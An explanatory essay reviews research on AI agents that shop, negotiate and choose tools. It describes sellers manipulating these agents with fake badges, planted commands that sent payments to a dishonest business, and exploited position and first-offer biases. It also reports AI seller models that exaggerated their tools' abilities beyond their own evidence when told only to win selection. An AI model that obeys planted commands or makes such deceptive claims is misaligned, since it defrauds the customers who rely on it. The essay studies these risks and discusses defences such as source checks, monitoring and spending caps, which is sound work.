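A chatbot that advises an investor can go wrong in two ways. It can misread good evidence, for instance by treating "sales were lower" as neutral news, and a more capable model should make this mistake less often. It can also be misled by false articles that the company it is assessing paid for, even if it understands every word. Better reading alone can't prevent this, because the company controlled the evidence and nothing in the articles shows that they are false.

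Suppose 30% of the data tools in an online store can do a certain job, and all of them are described as able to do it. If 10% of the other tools are falsely described the same way, a tool with that description has a 0.30/(0.30 + 0.07) = 81% chance of being able to do the job. If all the other tools are falsely described that way, the chance drops to 30%, the same as for a tool picked at random, and a more capable AI reading the same descriptions can't improve on it.

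### AI agents that shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop built to study how AI agents choose. A model saw eight products in two rows of four, with prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews, and had to buy one for a typical customer. In one test, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% and GPT-4.1 about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. No seller was misleading the models, so these were reading errors. When one product was 1% cheaper instead, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. Newer models generally made fewer such mistakes.

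The researchers then shuffled the products, changed their prices and ratings slightly, and added labels at random. From the models' choices they estimated how attractive each feature made a product. If U is a product's total attractiveness, the probability that the model buys product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ),

where the sum covers all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to U, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or 2.9. A product that it would otherwise buy 10% of the time then sells 24% of the time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash the figure is 43%. A "Sponsored" label reduced the 10% to between 8% and 9%, depending on the model.

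Claude Sonnet 4 was also about five times as likely to buy a product when it was near the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

The shop awards the "Overall Pick" badge, but a seller can write something that looks similar. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, correctly chose the best product because of its construction and how it handled heat. After the researchers added a fake "Amazon's Choice" label to a worse product, the model switched to that one. It had the evidence it needed both times, but gave the label too much weight the second time.

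Allouah and colleagues also had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the AI buyer, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. Only one seller at a time used a rewritten description, and the gains would probably shrink if rivals did the same.

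### Agents that deal with other agents

Microsoft's experiment put AI on both sides of the market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with one agent for each. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The researchers scored each purchase as

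utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer wanted and 0 if anything is missing. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $15, a correct order at $13 therefore leaves the customer 30 − 13 = $17 better off, and an order without one of the dishes leaves the customer $13 worse off.

Some businesses' descriptions contained false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or commands to the customer's agent. Hardly any of this worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It mostly failed on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful commands. GPT-4o and two small open models were easier to manipulate, and commands often led each of them to send every payment to the dishonest business.

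The stronger models were harder to fool with false text, but in some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. All the models favoured the first offer, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. A restaurant could exploit this by replying faster, without improving its food. How much that harms the customer depends on whether a better offer was about to arrive.

Some newer models also handled long lists of options worse than the older GPT-4o. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

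The published results of both studies cover only models from 2025 or earlier, and later experiments have used different designs. Harvard Business Review (2026) reported a test of eight common promotional tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people. Other tactics, such as scarcity messages ("only two left"), had inconsistent or negative effects. These results give dishonest sellers a reason to buy fake five-star reviews.

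Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence, or cue, to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the cues each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. The main model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the amounts may be out of date.

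The claim that a product was "chosen by over 10,000 customers" would be useful information if it were true, and the model in this test had no way to check it. Paying extra for the product therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model misread anything.

### Strong buyers and inflated claims

The most informative test of recent models is Tang, Bai and colleagues' *Toolflation* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as buyers. Both models already have successors. For each of 360 questions, such as what an Amazon product's bestseller rank was, the buyers chose one of ten real data tools from short descriptions. The researchers had already run every tool on all 30 products, so they knew which tools could answer each question. With the vendors' own descriptions, the buyers succeeded 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 28% for a random choice.

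AI sellers then took over writing the tool descriptions. In each of 19 rounds, a seller saw its rivals' descriptions, how many times buyers had picked each tool, and an example of its own tool's output. Its instructions set the goal of being selected more often and didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. The researchers repeated this with five seller models, on both the Amazon tools and a second set for Instagram.

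All five models came to claim more than their tools delivered. Four exaggerated only mildly, and their buyers did about as well as before or better, because the new descriptions also listed more of what the good tools could do. Gemini 3.8 Flash exaggerated much more. Its sellers claimed that their tools returned data which their own example showed they didn't, and copied the most popular descriptions until all ten sounded alike. The buyers then mostly took whichever tool came first in the list. Their success rate fell to about 30% on the Amazon questions. On the Instagram questions it fell from between 74% and 80% to 40%, compared with 35% for a random choice.

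The buyers were the same throughout, so their ability can't explain the difference between 89% and 30%. However, the experiment removed most of what a buyer could use to protect itself. Buyers saw no vendor names, reviews or technical details. Each session also ended as soon as they picked a tool, so they couldn't notice a failure and try another, as agents often can outside the experiment.

### Better models for strategic users

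Sellers and applicants also benefit from better models. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that adding a made-up clinical citation to a product's description helped the product as much as a real improvement worth 0.17 rating points, and writing one costs nothing. A language model can write many versions of such a description, test them on another model and start again after an update.

People can also ask a language model how to respond to a scoring rule. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compared this advice with the best response predicted by the theory of strategic classification. In each of five settings, 1,000 simulated people could put effort into changing features such as their education or number of credit lines. In the theoretical version, they knew roughly which changes would raise their score fastest, and an effort of e carried a penalty of ½e². The language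 models received a description of the task and the person, but not the scoring rule.

| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

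*Average increase in the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from Xie and colleagues.*

In hiring, law school and public assistance, at least one model matched or beat the theory without seeing the rule. The models may have recommended more effort than the higher score was worth, so beating the theory doesn't mean their advice was better overall.

In the loan setting, the language models' advice hardly raised scores. The rule happened to reward people for having more real-estate loans, and the theoretical borrowers put most of their effort into getting them. Their scores rose by 0.095, but their actual qualification, which depended on income and debt, rose by only 0.001. The language models mostly gave the conventional advice to reduce debt and earn more. An adviser that could see the rule, or the results of many applicants, might well have discovered that more real-estate loans raised scores.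 The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice exactly, which real applicants often won't.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that a better model can get its side better prices. Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them during the negotiations. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. If both sides switched to Opus, these two effects would almost cancel out.

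People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger one did. This was bargaining among colleagues, not gaming, but it suggests that people who lose out because of their agent may not notice, and so may not ask anyone to fix it.

### The argument for a ceiling on autonomy

If capability helps both sides, gaming may limit how far anyone can trust an AI system to decide alone, however capable it becomes. The argument is that valuable decisions attract people who adapt to them and so change the evidence. Tests done before deployment then no longer show how well the system works, and its decisions get worse if nobody is monitoring it.

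People do adapt to AI systems when there are rewards for it, and those rewards are growing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research products and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. But many people don't adapt even when it takes little effort. For example, only a small share of CVs contain hidden text. In some cases nobody has a reason to adapt, such as when a factory predicts how soon its own machines will wear out.

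How much gaming to expect depends partly on how long a trick lasts. Suppose a seller spends F to find a trick that earns b per decision. The trick pays if it works on more than F/b decisions before somebody stops it. If F is $5,000 and b is $2, that is 2,500 decisions. A company that looked for tricks after every 1,000 decisions would make this one unprofitable. But if a language model cuts the cost of finding the trick to $500, the seller breaks even after 250 decisions, and the same checks come too late to prevent a profit.

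The claim about testing is right for ordinary tests. A developer who tested the buyers in *Toolflation* on the vendors' own descriptions would have measured 89% and learned nothing about how the buyers would do against Gemini's sellers. A test that includes opponents is more useful. The phone-scoring experiment in Kenya was such a test, and the model built to anticipate gaming held up better than the ordinary one when people knew the formula. But these tests cover only the tricks that the testers, or the models playing the opponents, come up with.

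Monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. In every market where the buyers' success collapsed, the number of claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence became unusually high within three rewrites, and no later than the round when success first fell. Tang and colleagues could see this because they had the sellers' evidence, and a platform would need similar access.

The last step, that unattended decisions get worse, confuses approving each decision with maintaining the system that makes them. Nobody at Google approves each search result, but engineers have spent decades repairing the system that produces them. The argument is therefore much stronger against leaving a system without maintenance than against automating individual decisions. Decisions also don't always keep getting worse. Simulated traders lost only a small part of their gains to spoofing because they could stop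 relying on the order book. The AI buyers' performance fell almost to chance because the sellers wrote everything the buyers could see.

### Replies to the argument

The most direct response is to check claims at their source. Tang and colleagues propose that a platform show each tool's past outputs next to the vendor's description, though they didn't test this. A capable agent could also test a tool on a product whose price it already knows. Greater capability could help most here, because it makes gathering new evidence easier. Some claims can't be checked at the time of purchase, such as a claim that a chair will last ten years.

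Using more computation on each decision helps reduce misreading. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned less. But a model can't distinguish between ten descriptions that all make the same claims by reasoning longer, so the extra computation is better used for looking for information elsewhere.

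Costly signals work if they cost a bad seller more than a good one. Suppose a $20 tool comes with a money-back guarantee. If it fails 5% of customers, the guarantee costs the seller an average of $1 per sale, and if it fails 70%, the cost is $14. Language models made a well-tailored cover letter easy for everybody to write, but they can't make this guarantee cheap for the seller of a bad tool. The platform still has to make sure sellers pay the refunds.

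Liability also makes false claims expensive. Adding one sentence that told Gemini's sellers to claim only what their tools return made their exaggeration mild, but vendors have little reason to add it unless they face a penalty for false claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes a reputation penalty that doesn't require the platform to know which claims are true. That kind of penalty needs some other sign of dishonesty, such as complaints, and a seller could fake complaints about a competitor, much as firms once pointed bad links at their rivals' websites. Anthropic also says that legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet.

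People are gamed too. The models in Allouah and colleagues' shop reacted to price about as strongly as human shoppers do, and human shoppers also favour prominent positions and endorsements. A person who read ten identical descriptions would do no better than Claude Opus 5. A human reviewer therefore helps only if they know, or can find out, something the AI doesn't know.

This reply works against anyone who compares AI with a perfect judge. But unlike human shoppers, who differ from one another, a popular model has the same weaknesses wherever it is used, so a trick that works on one customer's agent will probably work on many others. The advantage is that the developer can also fix all of those agents at once.

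### Which decisions the argument reaches

The argument matters most when mistakes are serious, come to light slowly, are hard to check for and can't be undone.

| Decision | Cost of a mistake | When it shows | Ways to check first | Ways to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a data tool | Small | Within seconds | Run the tool | Try another |
| Buying a kettle | Small | Within days or weeks | Compare specifications | Return it |
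| Trading on the order book | Varies | Within seconds | Few, since intent is hidden | Trade back, often at a loss |
| Shortlisting applicants | Large for those rejected | Never, for those rejected | Supervised test | Reopen the vacancy, if there is still time |
| Making a loan | Large | After months or years | Payment records | Recover part of the money |
| Suggesting a supplement | Possibly severe | Often unclear | Clinical evidence, if any exists | Perhaps none |

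An agent that picks data tools can work alone fairly safely if it is allowed to test them and switch. Working alone is least safe in the supplement case, because someone who takes an untested compound due to a planted forum post may never connect a later illness with the recommendation, so the system is never corrected. Bansal and colleagues likewise suggest that agents should assist people with high-stakes transactions rather than replace them.

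Fast feedback alone isn't enough to prevent gaming. A trading algorithm can detect a loss within seconds, but it may not be able to tell whether a spoofed order or bad luck caused it, and it can repeat the mistake thousands of times in a day. Losses on small purchases can add up in the same way.

The owner can limit the damage without detecting any trick by capping how much the agent may spend between checks. If the agent can make 20 purchases of up to $50 each before somebody reviews them, the owner can lose at most $1,000. An applicant whom the software wrongly rejects has no such protection, because the employer sets the limits but the applicant bears the loss.
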